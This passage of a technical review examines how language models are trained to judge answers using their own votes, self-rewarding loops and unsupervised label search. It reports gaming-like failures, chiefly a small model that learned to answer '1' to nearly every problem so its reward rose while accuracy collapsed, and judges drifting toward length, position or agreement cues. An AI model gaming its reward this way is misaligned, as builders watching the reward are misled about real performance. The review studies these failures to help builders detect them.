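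*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 because all of its answers now agreed, so a builder who watched only the reward would have thought that training was going well.

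However, He and colleagues found that larger models are not always safer. Qwen3-1.7B remained stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter model outlasted an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family. Stability seems to depend mainly on whether a model's confident answers are usually right, which may not improve with size. The amount of data mattered too, as training on 512 or more problems caused a collapse but training on 128 or fewer did not.

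Wrong votes are not always harmful. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, examined how individual labels change a model's weights. Each training step combines many problems, and unrelated errors largely cancel out. When they reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, the overall direction of the update stayed the same, but it changed badly when they reversed the same share using a rule based on answer length.

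The distinction between random and systematic errors is especially important for judges, whose errors are often systematic. A judge that favors longer answers, or whichever answer comes first, makes the same kind of mistake on many pairs. If its votes are used as labels, those mistakes won't cancel out. Builders should therefore check what a candidate model's errors have in common, as well as how often they occur.

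### A pilot test before training

A few hundred pairs with trustworthy labels are enough to find most of these problems before training. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, give a standard formula for the number needed:

n ≈ z² × p(1 − p) / ε²

Here p is the expected accuracy, ε is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The required number of labels is highest when p is 50%, where a margin of seven percentage points requires 196 labels. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

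A sensible pilot would use about 400 pairs of answers on the subjects that the evaluator will judge. Half should come from the planned pipeline, and half should contain real mistakes by the models that the evaluator will later assess. This gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for each half. Someone with enough expertise should choose the better answer in every pair without seeing the pipeline's label. Comparing these choices with the pipeline's labels for the first half also shows how many of those labels are wrong.

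The candidate should then judge each pair ten times, five times in each order, with the same sampling settings as the real pipeline. Trying at least two prompts would help, because a poor result may be due to the prompt. When He and colleagues trained models on number puzzles using the models' own checks as rewards, an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded with both checking prompts they tried, but the pretrained-only version succeeded with only one.

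The builder should record these results before applying any filter:

- the share of judgments that contain no usable verdict
- the share of all verdicts that are right
- the share of pairs on which most verdicts are wrong
- the difference in accuracy when the better answer comes first and when it comes second
- how often the candidate chooses the longer answer when it is the worse one

No study gives a minimum accuracy for a starting judge. As a first requirement, its accuracy should exceed 50% by more than the margin of error, which means at least 57% on 200 pairs. Collecting more verdicts on the same pairs does little to reduce this margin, because the pairs are only a sample. A judge that barely passes is risky, particularly if its votes will set the labels. With voting, the share of pairs with mostly wrong verdicts matters more than average accuracy, since it approximates the share of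 labels that would be wrong.

A candidate may do well on the half of the test made of the pipeline's pairs but poorly on the half made of real mistakes. In that case, the builder should change how the pipeline makes its pairs before looking for a larger model.

If the candidate does poorly on both halves, the simplest remedy is to use a stronger model as the first judge. Another is to use a small number of labels to train the candidate to check answers. Kato and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using 200 math problems with known answers. The trained checker selected 2,911 solutions from 100,000 problems without answers, and the same starting model was then trained on those solutions and the original 200. It reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 26.6% after training on the 200 labelled problems alone and 30.6% after training on 3,000. The test had only 500 problems, so the 3.5-point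 gain could be partly chance. Still, it suggests that training can improve a small model's poor checking.

He and colleagues propose a different pilot, in which a builder trains each candidate on its own majority votes and counts the steps until it collapses. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They describe the test as needing no labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with those based on the correct answers, so detecting it requires labels. The definition would also have to change for a judge with two choices, because a judge that always answered A would still be right on about half of a balanced set, far above the 1% threshold.

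The pilot may show that a candidate judges some subjects well and others badly. The builder can then begin with pairs from the stronger subjects, as Roy and colleagues began with easier problems, and test the candidate again before adding the rest. For subjects where most verdicts are still wrong, the labels should come from people, an answer key or a stronger model.

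## Starting without a preference-aligned model

The pilot test measures how often a candidate agrees with trusted labels, but it doesn't show what a poor candidate lacks. It may lack alignment with people's preferences, which *Self-Taught Evaluators* makes a condition of its method. But other researchers have trained judges with much less preference data, in one case with no preference labels. Their results suggest that a judge needs a source for its standard of quality, but that preference training is only one possible source.

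### Three requirements in one

The condition that Wang and colleagues set covers three different abilities:

- following the judging prompt, which means reading the criteria, comparing the two answers and ending with a verdict in the required form
- telling better from worse, which means noticing differences that matter, such as a wrong figure or a missed constraint
- sharing the intended standard, which means weighing those differences as the people who will rely on the evaluator would

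A model can follow the prompt and notice every difference between two answers without sharing the standard by which they should be judged. Suppose a pharmacy customer asks how to get rid of old medicine. One answer gives the correct method in a sentence, and the other adds a page of warnings. A capable model can describe that difference, but it can't tell from the two answers whether the pharmacy wants the warnings.

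The steps of the *Self-Taught Evaluators* pipeline depend on these abilities to different degrees.

| Step | Following the prompt | Telling better from worse | Sharing the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the instruction | Needed | Helps | Affects the style of the preferred answers |
| Writing and answering a modified instruction | Needed, in a strict format | Needed, or the second answer may also be right | Hardly matters |
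| Writing the 15 judgments | Needed for a usable verdict | Needed for sound reasons | Affects the reasons |
| Judging new answers after training | Learned from the training data | Partly learned, partly from the starting weights | Mostly from the starting weights |

Whether the starting model shares human preferences matters little while the pipeline is making its data. Almost everyone prefers an answer to the question they asked over an answer to a different one, so a model with unusual preferences could still produce correctly labelled pairs. But when the finished evaluator chooses between two adequate answers, it must rely on the preferences already in its starting weights.

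When a judge's own verdicts become the labels, its standard matters much earlier because any odd preferences go directly into the training data. The projects that have come closest to starting without a preference-aligned model all use such labels, so they are a harder test of that approach than the original pipeline would be.

### A million labels before self-training

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained a judge on a large amount of preference data before having it label new data itself. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already preference-aligned. They also trained a separate model, Qwen3-14B, to write a justification when given two answers and a label. Its training data was HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 comparisons in which people had explained their choices. This model wrote justifications for a million labelled pairs from public datasets, and the judge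 was trained on these pairs and their justifications. Some of the labels came from models rather than people.

The judge then went through three rounds of self-training. In each round, it gave several verdicts on each of 750,000 new examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The most common verdict became the label, and the researchers kept the 500,000 labels with the highest confidence. The explainer then justified those labels, and the judge trained again on the old and new data together. Keeping 300,000 labels per round gave the judge too little to learn from, and keeping 700,000 included too many errors. Finally, the judge trained directly on HelpSteer3.

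The researchers removed parts of the method in turn and scored the judge on RM-Bench.

| Version | RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7 |
| Judge justifies its own labels, without the explainer | 84.1 |
| No million labelled pairs | 82.6 |
| Self-training on verdicts alone, without justifications | 80.4 |
| Million labelled pairs only, without justifications or self-training | 79.2 |

The last two rows differ by only 1.2 points, so the judge's own verdicts seem to have added little on their own. Written justifications account for much more of the improvement, which matters for the alignment question because the explainer had learned to write them from human feedback. In a smaller test with 100,000 labelled pairs, justifications from the trained explainer gave a score of 74.3, compared with 64.7 for justifications from GPT-4o, which the researchers only prompted. GPT-4o is generally the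 stronger model, so the explainer probably learned something from the human explanations about what people look for, although some of the gap may come from a difference in format.

The version without the million labelled pairs still scored 82.6, but this doesn't show that labels are unnecessary, because that judge also started from an aligned model and learned from an explainer trained on human choices. *GRAM-R²* therefore shows that self-training can extend a standard the judge already has, but not what would happen to a judge that started without one.

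The confidence threshold doesn't help with this, because a judge can assign high confidence to a preference that its intended users don't share, such as one for formal answers.

### Human labels for helpfulness only

*Constitutional AI* (2022), an older project by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reduced the human contribution in a different way. The researchers wanted to make a chatbot harmless without collecting human labels about harm. They started with a chatbot they had already trained on human preferences for helpfulness, and had it criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles. A model then used the same kind of principle to choose the less harmful of two answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices mixed with human choices about helpfulness.

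The method replaced only one category of label, so human preferences still entered through the starting chatbot, the helpfulness labels and the principles.

However, the model that chose between the answers had typically only been pretrained. The researchers gave it a principle and two answers and compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B. When they wanted written reasoning before the choice, they used the helpful chatbot, because it was better at this. So judging without written reasoning apparently required less earlier training than judging with it. A self-trained evaluator learns from judgments that include written reasoning, so a pretrained-only model is a less natural starting point for it.

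### A few thousand human examples

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started from a version of Llama 2 70B that had only been pretrained, and used just a few thousand human examples. It trained one model both to answer instructions and to judge the answers.

All the human data came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people had ranked several answers to each request. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 requests with their top-ranked answers. They then had this model score other ranked answers out of five, with a short justification for each score. They kept the evaluations whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had, which gave them 1,630 examples of judging.

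After training on both sets, the model made its own data. It wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The first round had 3,964 pairs and the second had 6,942.

| Stage of training | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| 3,200 instruction examples | 65.1% |
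| 1,630 judging examples added | 78.7% |
| First round of self-made pairs | 80.4% |
| Second round of self-made pairs | 81.7% |

The judging examples account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained, and the two rounds of self-made pairs account for the other three. The test rankings also came from Open Assistant, so the judge was trained on the preferences of the same group of people. Its agreement with a different group might have risen less.

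There is good evidence that the judging examples taught the model how to carry out the task, and they may also have taught it the annotators' standard. When Yuan and colleagues left the examples out, the model often failed to give a score in the required form, and the scores it did give were mostly 4. Since a pair needs two different scores, the same number of requests produced only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The resulting models still followed instructions better than the one trained on instruction examples alone, but they did much worse than the models trained with the judging examples.

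A change of wording had an even larger effect. The researchers tried two judging prompts on the model that had seen only instruction examples. One had the model choose among five described levels of quality, and the other had it add a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. Agreement with the human rankings was 26.6% with the first prompt and 65.1% with the second. The weights were identical, so preferences in them can't explain the difference. A builder who tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the model needed alignment rather than a prompt that broke the task into parts.

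Yuan and colleagues also used two aligned models outside the judging loop. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new requests, and Claude 2 compared saved copies of the model to help decide when to stop training. Claude 2's role matters more because it let another company's preference training influence which copy they kept.

Even so, the study is good evidence that a judge doesn't need to start from a commercially aligned model. Fewer than 5,000 human examples were enough to start the loop. But the researchers used human rankings to choose both the answers and the judgments in those examples, so human preferences entered just before the loop began instead of during the model's earlier training.

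### Labels without any human choices

The strongest evidence against the alignment condition comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They trained pretrained-only versions of Llama 3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet as judges, without any preference labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that predict one another well.

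Each example is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and each label is True or False. ICM gives a labelled set D the score

U(D) = α × [sum over i of log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples)] − (number of contradictions)

Here x_i is a claim, y_i is its label, and P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to that label given the other examples. α sets the weight of this probability relative to contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

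Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests, and the reverse of each. To avoid contradictions, exactly one claim in each pair must be labelled true. Given that honesty is more harmless than lying, a model will assign a high probability to writing correct code being more harmless than cheating, so labelling both claims as true gets a high score.

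Reversing every label, so that lying and cheating count as harmless, also produces no contradictions. The reversed labels score lower only because the model has learned from its pretraining text how people use the word "harmless". Human preferences therefore enter the formula only through the model's probabilities.

ICM begins its search with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a bad set of labels, but it keeps fewer of these as the search goes on. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, Llama 8B's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell only moderately.

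After fine-tuning on the labels that ICM found for Alpaca, a set of user requests with two answers each, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority of four people 68.0% of the time. It agreed 65.5% of the time after training on labels from individual people and 65.2% after training on GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had been through extensive preference training, but its labels were no better than the pretrained model's own.

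However, these scores are all low. The people who labelled Alpaca often disagreed, so a judge with a fairly crude idea of helpfulness might do about as well as a good one. ICM can match ordinary human labels on this dataset, but a dataset with clearer answers would better test how much of the human standard the model had acquired.

### A reward model for Claude

Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs for Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a reward model on them. It averaged about 79% on RewardBench, less than a reward model trained on the same number of high-quality human labels. The largest differences were on two hard parts of the test, where most of the reward models did little better than guessing but the one trained on human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than the human labels.

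Finally, they used the two Sonnet reward models to train two chatbots. The chatbots got similar average scores from a third reward model, which Anthropic used in production. The chatbot trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

If pretrained-only models mainly lacked human preferences, the opposite pattern would be more likely, since chat and safety depend on preferences more than math does. Here the pretrained model seems to have had a usable standard for judging chat but trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones on hard problems. Wen and colleagues offer another explanation, which could also be true: Anthropic's human labels were probably better for math and coding than for other subjects.

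People still contributed a lot to this result. The researchers set the standard by telling the model to look for the output that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They also wrote the rule against contradictions. Without that rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict from one another. The researchers say that in practice people would still have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

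They also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. In each pair of poems, the preferred one mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in ordinary writing about poetry would lead a model to this preference, so the search could not find it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It describes ICM and related methods as favoring the behavior with the shortest description. A preference for poems that mention the sun takes extra words to describe, and no label or instruction indicated that preference.

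### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In their reply, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its results. One co-author, Fabien Roger, had also worked on the original study.

In the original study, the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B did no better than guessing on Alpaca when its prompt contained no examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues added a single example with a random label, the model came within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. A random label contains no information about which answers people prefer, so the example can only have shown the model what kind of response to give. The original prompts also ended with a stray space, after which Llama tends to produce a number instead of a word.

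On this task, the pretrained model mainly had trouble following the judging prompt, and correct labels barely improved its standard of judgment. They helped more in math, where random labels raised GSM8K accuracy to about 61% and correct labels raised it to about 68%.

Simple methods also performed almost as well as ICM after fine-tuning. On Alpaca and GSM8K, taking the model's first guesses, correcting any contradictions between them, and training on the result nearly matched ICM. ICM's search therefore seems less important than its first results suggested.

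Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the search itself on Alpaca. With the published code and the original settings, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. A builder without trusted labels wouldn't know when to stop. ICM also took hours on four high-end processors for those 256 examples, because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of labels.

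Human labels also had an advantage with larger datasets. With more than ten times as much data, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. These methods had already brought out most of what the model could do, but it could still learn from more correct labels. The researchers didn't run ICM at this size.

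### When the model finds the wrong standard

Canavan, Shrivastava and several of the same colleagues then built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They gave pretrained-only Llama models data that could be judged by either of two standards, and used the prompt to specify which one they wanted.

Some of the data came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, with each statement labeled for both truth and political leaning. When the prompt called for political leaning, every method's labels matched it. But nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than truth when the prompt called for truth. Similarly, most methods identified toxic online comments even when the researchers had specified sexually explicit ones.

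In another test, the researchers presented two solutions to a math problem and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to a solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by less than two. The loss seems to depend on how strongly the model responds to a feature, and models respond strongly to agreement.

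This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace preference training with a written standard. A bank might tell a pretrained judge to prefer answers that follow its lending policy, but the judge might separate polite answers from blunt ones instead. Its labels would be consistent with each other, so a score like ICM's would be high despite the mistake.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Every unsupervised method rated the opinions with about as much confidence as the solutions. A confidence threshold like the one in *GRAM-R²* might therefore keep many labels on matters of opinion.

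The study is limited evidence about self-trained judges. Its methods used prompts or simple readings of a model's internal activity, without fine-tuning or written reasoning. A judge that must explain its verdict might stick to the requested standard more reliably. One difficulty in the study, training data with too few examples of one label, is also easy to avoid with pairs, since a builder can put the better answer first half the time.

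### Whose standards pretraining supplies

Any usable standard in a pretrained model must have come from the people who wrote its training text. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, give some idea of whose standard it is. They applied ICM to four pretrained-only models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice.

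ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model on a sample from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgments. This was about as good as fine-tuning on human labels. Results were less even on ETHICS, a benchmark that divides its questions by type of moral reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgments, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.

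These benchmarks reflect the views of particular groups. The paid annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and some of its scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behavior. The same kind of people write much of the English text on the internet, and a pretrained model may also have seen some of the scenarios. So Alizadeh and colleagues show that pretraining can supply the common moral views of English-speaking internet users. A hospital or a court may need a judge with a quite different standard, and agreement with Norm Bank provides little evidence about whether pretraining can supply that standard.

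*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work making a more general claim, that ordinary next-word training gives every pretrained model a powerful, general-purpose reward model. In a simple sense, every pretrained model must contain a reward model, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text and a developer can turn those probabilities into scores. *Constitutional AI* did this with the probabilities of the letters A and B.

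But a score only helps if it follows the right standard. A model trained on text from millions of writers gives high probability to what such writers would say, including their errors and prejudices. A prompt can make it imitate a careful reviewer instead of an angry commenter, and examples can make the imitation more specific. So although every model has a score, developers still need to choose a standard and check that the model follows it.

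### Whether alignment is necessary

The evidence as a whole shows that not every judge needs separate preference training, so the condition in *Self-Taught Evaluators* should not be read strictly. Yuan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained and needed only a few thousand human examples. Wen and colleagues needed no labels even for chat preferences as general as helpfulness.

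This doesn't show that a judge can do without human preferences. ICM worked when the researchers named a standard that people often discuss, and it failed when the model had no way to infer the standard they wanted. The model had learned what "helpful" and "harmless" mean from pretraining text, and the prompt specified which standard to apply. Recent pretraining text probably also contains many chatbot answers, so even a pretrained-only model may have picked up some of the preferences that developers trained into earlier chatbots.

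In the poem experiment, Wen and colleagues could also have tested telling the model to prefer poems about the sun. The model would very likely have succeeded, since finding the word "sun" is easy. A builder can supply many unusual standards by telling the model what to prefer. The PolitiFact results show that this isn't always enough, because the model may respond more strongly to some other feature of the text.

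A builder who has only a pretrained model should therefore first get it to follow the prompt reliably. Adding a few examples to the prompt, even with unreliable labels, may fix much of what looks like poor judgment. The builder should then write down the intended standard and test the model on pairs where that standard conflicts with an obvious alternative, such as a correct but blunt answer against a friendly wrong one. If the model picks the friendly answer despite clear instructions, it should be trained on human choices. Yuan and colleagues used 1,630 judging examples, which is a reasonable first guess at how many are needed, although it comes from one experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model.

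### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have run the *Self-Taught Evaluators* pipeline on both a pretrained-only model and a preference-aligned model from the same family. Ahrabian, Malik, Yu and their colleagues compared starting weights, but all of their comparisons used outside labels or judgments, so they don't show how a pretrained-only model would do if it learned from its own.

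Ai2's Tulu 3 models and the pretrained Llama behind them would suit such a study. The pretrained-only, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions could each write training data for all three, giving nine combinations. This would separate the effect of alignment in the seed model from its effect in the starting weights. The pretrained-only version should get a few examples in its prompt so that formatting mistakes aren't mistaken for missing preferences. Each combination would need several runs to distinguish real differences from noise.

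The test would need some pairs in which one answer contains an error that an expert can confirm, and others in which both answers are correct and a defined group of people has chosen between them. If the three versions found errors equally well but the aligned ones agreed more often with people's choices, builders could ignore alignment when making a math or coding judge but would have to consider it for a judge of tone or policy.

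## Running repeated rounds and judging convergence

A builder who can't get a strong, well-aligned starting model may hope that repeated rounds will make up for it. If each round produces a better judge, and that judge writes better training data, the flaws of the first model might fade. Many loops do settle after a few rounds, and researchers call this convergence. The word can mean that any of these has stopped changing:

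- the evaluator's score on a benchmark
- its agreement with itself, meaning how often it repeats its own verdicts or those of its predecessor
- its agreement with an outside standard, such as experts' choices on the kind of answers it will have to judge

A self-training loop can settle on a bad judge. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with itself almost perfectly, and its accuracy stays the same from round to round. Even when a loop settles on a good judge, the result may still depend on the starting model. Ruling this out would require showing that loops with different starting models reach the same result.

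### *Self-Taught Evaluators* round by round

Wang and colleagues tested their evaluator after each of five rounds. The table separates Chat Hard from the rest of RewardBench and adds two tests based on human judgments, MT-Bench and HelpSteer2.

| Round | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Average of the other three categories | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 58.9 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
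| 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 89.6 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 90.3 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 90.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

The RewardBench gains in successive rounds were 8.5, 2.1, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.6 points, so about two thirds of the improvement came in the first round. The score was still rising slowly at the end, but only because of Chat Hard, as the average of the other three categories peaked in round three. Agreement with people on MT-Bench didn't improve after round one, and accuracy on HelpSteer2 levelled off around round four. About half of Chat Hard tests the same kind of mistake that the training pairs contain, so the last two rounds may mostly have made the evaluator better at spotting that mistake.

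The design of the loop probably explains much of the slowdown. Every round restarts from the same Llama weights and apparently uses the same pairs of answers, so the only things that change are the written judgments and which few pairs the filter drops. Once a judge can find a correct verdict for nearly every pair, the next judge is trained on almost the same data. Scores levelled off similarly when Wang and colleagues ran the loop on HelpSteer2's human labels, going from 85.6 to 86.3, 87.0 and 87.0. Shrinking gains therefore don't show whether generated labels are good or bad.

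They also don't show that the starting point has stopped mattering, because all five rounds belong to one run. The closest test is the run in which a model trained on human labels wrote the first judgments. Its lead over the label-free run had mostly disappeared after two rounds, so the first judge's influence does seem to fade. But both runs trained the same Llama weights on answers by Mixtral, so they can't show whether more rounds would make up for weaker weights or worse pairs.

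### A proof that the start fades

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical argument that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. They study a loop in which a model writes two answers to each prompt, rates them itself, and trains on the ratings. They measure the quality of the starting model by its condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / P(the model's likeliest answer)

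A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt has a condition number of 1. The number grows quickly when a model spreads its probability over many answers. Suppose the likeliest answer is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the condition number is about 38,000. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the condition number is about 2.7.

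Their first result concerns a single round. They count a prompt as a failure if, after training, the model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of one half or less. For the hardest problems of this kind, the share of failures is at least of the order of

√(κ₀ × log(size of the model class) / n)

Here κ₀ is the condition number of the starting model, n is the number of training examples, and the model class is the set of models that training could produce. With 20,000 examples and a class of a million models, the expression is about 0.04 for the model with κ₀ = 2.7. For the model with κ₀ = 38,000 it is above 1, so in the worst case a single round fails on a substantial share of prompts. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out logarithmic factors, and a loop with a high condition number may do well on a problem easier than the worst case.

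The second result covers T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

κ₀ appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. This is the basis for the claim that the effect of a poor start disappears. Fu and colleagues add that it fits the common experimental pattern of large early gains followed by a plateau.

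The proof needs several assumptions:

- The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it.
- The model class contains the ideal model for the training objective, and training finds the exact minimum of its loss.
- Every model in the sequence, including the first, gives its likeliest answer to every prompt a probability of at least c, which is above zero.
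- The likeliest answer always leads the runner-up by a fixed margin, γ, in log-probability.
- A parameter β, which sets how strongly training holds the new model close to the old one, is no larger than about 1/√n.
- Each round draws n new examples from the current model, with prompts from the same source.

Fu and colleagues prove the result for a finite class of models and extend it to a simple kind of model called linear softmax. They say that extending it to full transformers, the networks behind current language models, is a significant challenge.

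The assumption about c weakens the result a great deal. Because c is a minimum that includes the starting model, no prompt can add more than 1/c to the average that defines κ₀, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that stays, 1/√c, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. For the model with 0.9 per token, 1/√c is at least 194 however many rounds follow. Fu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of rounds needed to make the starting model's effect negligible, log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)), but for the same reason its value is never above zero. A proof that left the starting model out of the minimum might avoid this problem, but they don't give one.

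### Confidence in a wrong answer

Even with a better bound, the theorem would cover only how confident the model becomes in its top answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true or whether people like it.

With ideal training, each round raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β multiplies the penalty for moving away from the old model, as in the proof. If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling them. For example, suppose a model choosing between two answers starts with a probability of 0.60 on the wrong one.

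| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

This loop succeeds by the theorem's standard, because the condition number approaches 1 and the model soon passes any confidence threshold. But squaring never changes which answer is ahead, so the starting model determines the outcome. When n is large, the theorem allows only small values of β, which makes the model confident sooner. With 10,000 examples, β would be about 0.01, and a single ideal round would make the model practically certain of the wrong answer.

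Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim at any external preference, but they also call the process a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The small Qwen model that learned to answer "1" to nearly every math problem did amplify its own biases, yet its condition number would have been almost perfect.

The same arithmetic explains why such loops often help at first. Suppose each question has one possible wrong answer, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 on 70% of questions and 0.40 on the rest. A single attempt is right 54% of the time. After several rounds, the model always gives the answer that was more probable at the start. Its accuracy therefore rises quickly to 70%, the share of questions on which the starting model already favoured the right answer, and stops there. The starting model sets this plateau, but the plateau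 looks the same as one where the starting model no longer matters.

The theorem fits *Self-Taught Evaluators* much less well than it fits a judge that learns from its own votes, because in *Self-Taught Evaluators* a constructed label can override a judge that is confident and wrong. The condition number is also a poor measure of a judge's quality. If a judge gives only a verdict of A or B, the number always lies between 1 and 2, however good or bad the judge is.

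### Better answers from a judge that stopped improving

Experiments show that a self-rewarding loop can converge in one sense but not in another. In an early experiment, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a preference-aligned model, and fine-tuned it on judging examples built from human rankings. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times. It also compared its own judgments of the same answer and picked the better ones, a role they call the meta-judge. The model trained on its preferred answers in every round and on its preferred judgments in the first two.

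| Round | Win rate of its answers against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement of its judging with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 63.0% |

The win rates come from a GPT-4 judge and are adjusted for length. They rose in every round, while the model's agreement with human rankings peaked in round two and ended where it had begun. Those rankings covered only 190 prompts, so some of the change in agreement between rounds is probably noise, but there is no sign of a lasting gain.

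Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test. Another of their results fits this explanation. When the model picked the best and worst of several answers by the original Llama, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.7% after fine-tuning to 64.5% after four rounds. The judge may have improved on answers like its own but not on human-written ones, which would seriously limit it as a general evaluator.

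The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. It preferred the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. The meta-judge's choices had become very consistent but carried almost no information about which judgment was right. Wu and colleagues then stopped training the model to judge and trained it only to answer in the last two rounds.

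### Why loops stall

A self-rewarding model has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that training on these forced choices makes a model overconfident and that the errors build up over rounds, especially in models with around 7 billion parameters. They consider such models too weak to judge answers through prompting, so their method ranks answers by how much more probable each is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model.

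This loop provably converges if each training step finds its minimum. But each pair's label is, by definition, the one that best fits the current model's judgments. The proof therefore doesn't show that the labels are right, and a loop could meet the proof's conditions with every label wrong.

Their remedy compares the current model's ranking of the answers with the previous round's. If the two rankings agree, training proceeds normally. The less they agree, the more weight the training loss gives to the opposite label:

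loss = C × loss(label) + (1 − C) × loss(reversed label)

C measures how much the two models' rankings agree. At C = 1, the method is ordinary preference training. At C = 0.5, the two labels have equal weight, so the model learns to treat the answers as equally good. On GSM8K, a Llama 3 model scored 78.4 before the loop. Two rounds of plain self-rewarding lowered this to 78.0 and then 77.5, while two rounds of *CREAM* raised it to 81.0 and then 81.7. The method removes doubtful labels, but a bias that both models share, such as a preference for long answers, makes their rankings agree, so the method treats the biased label as reliable.

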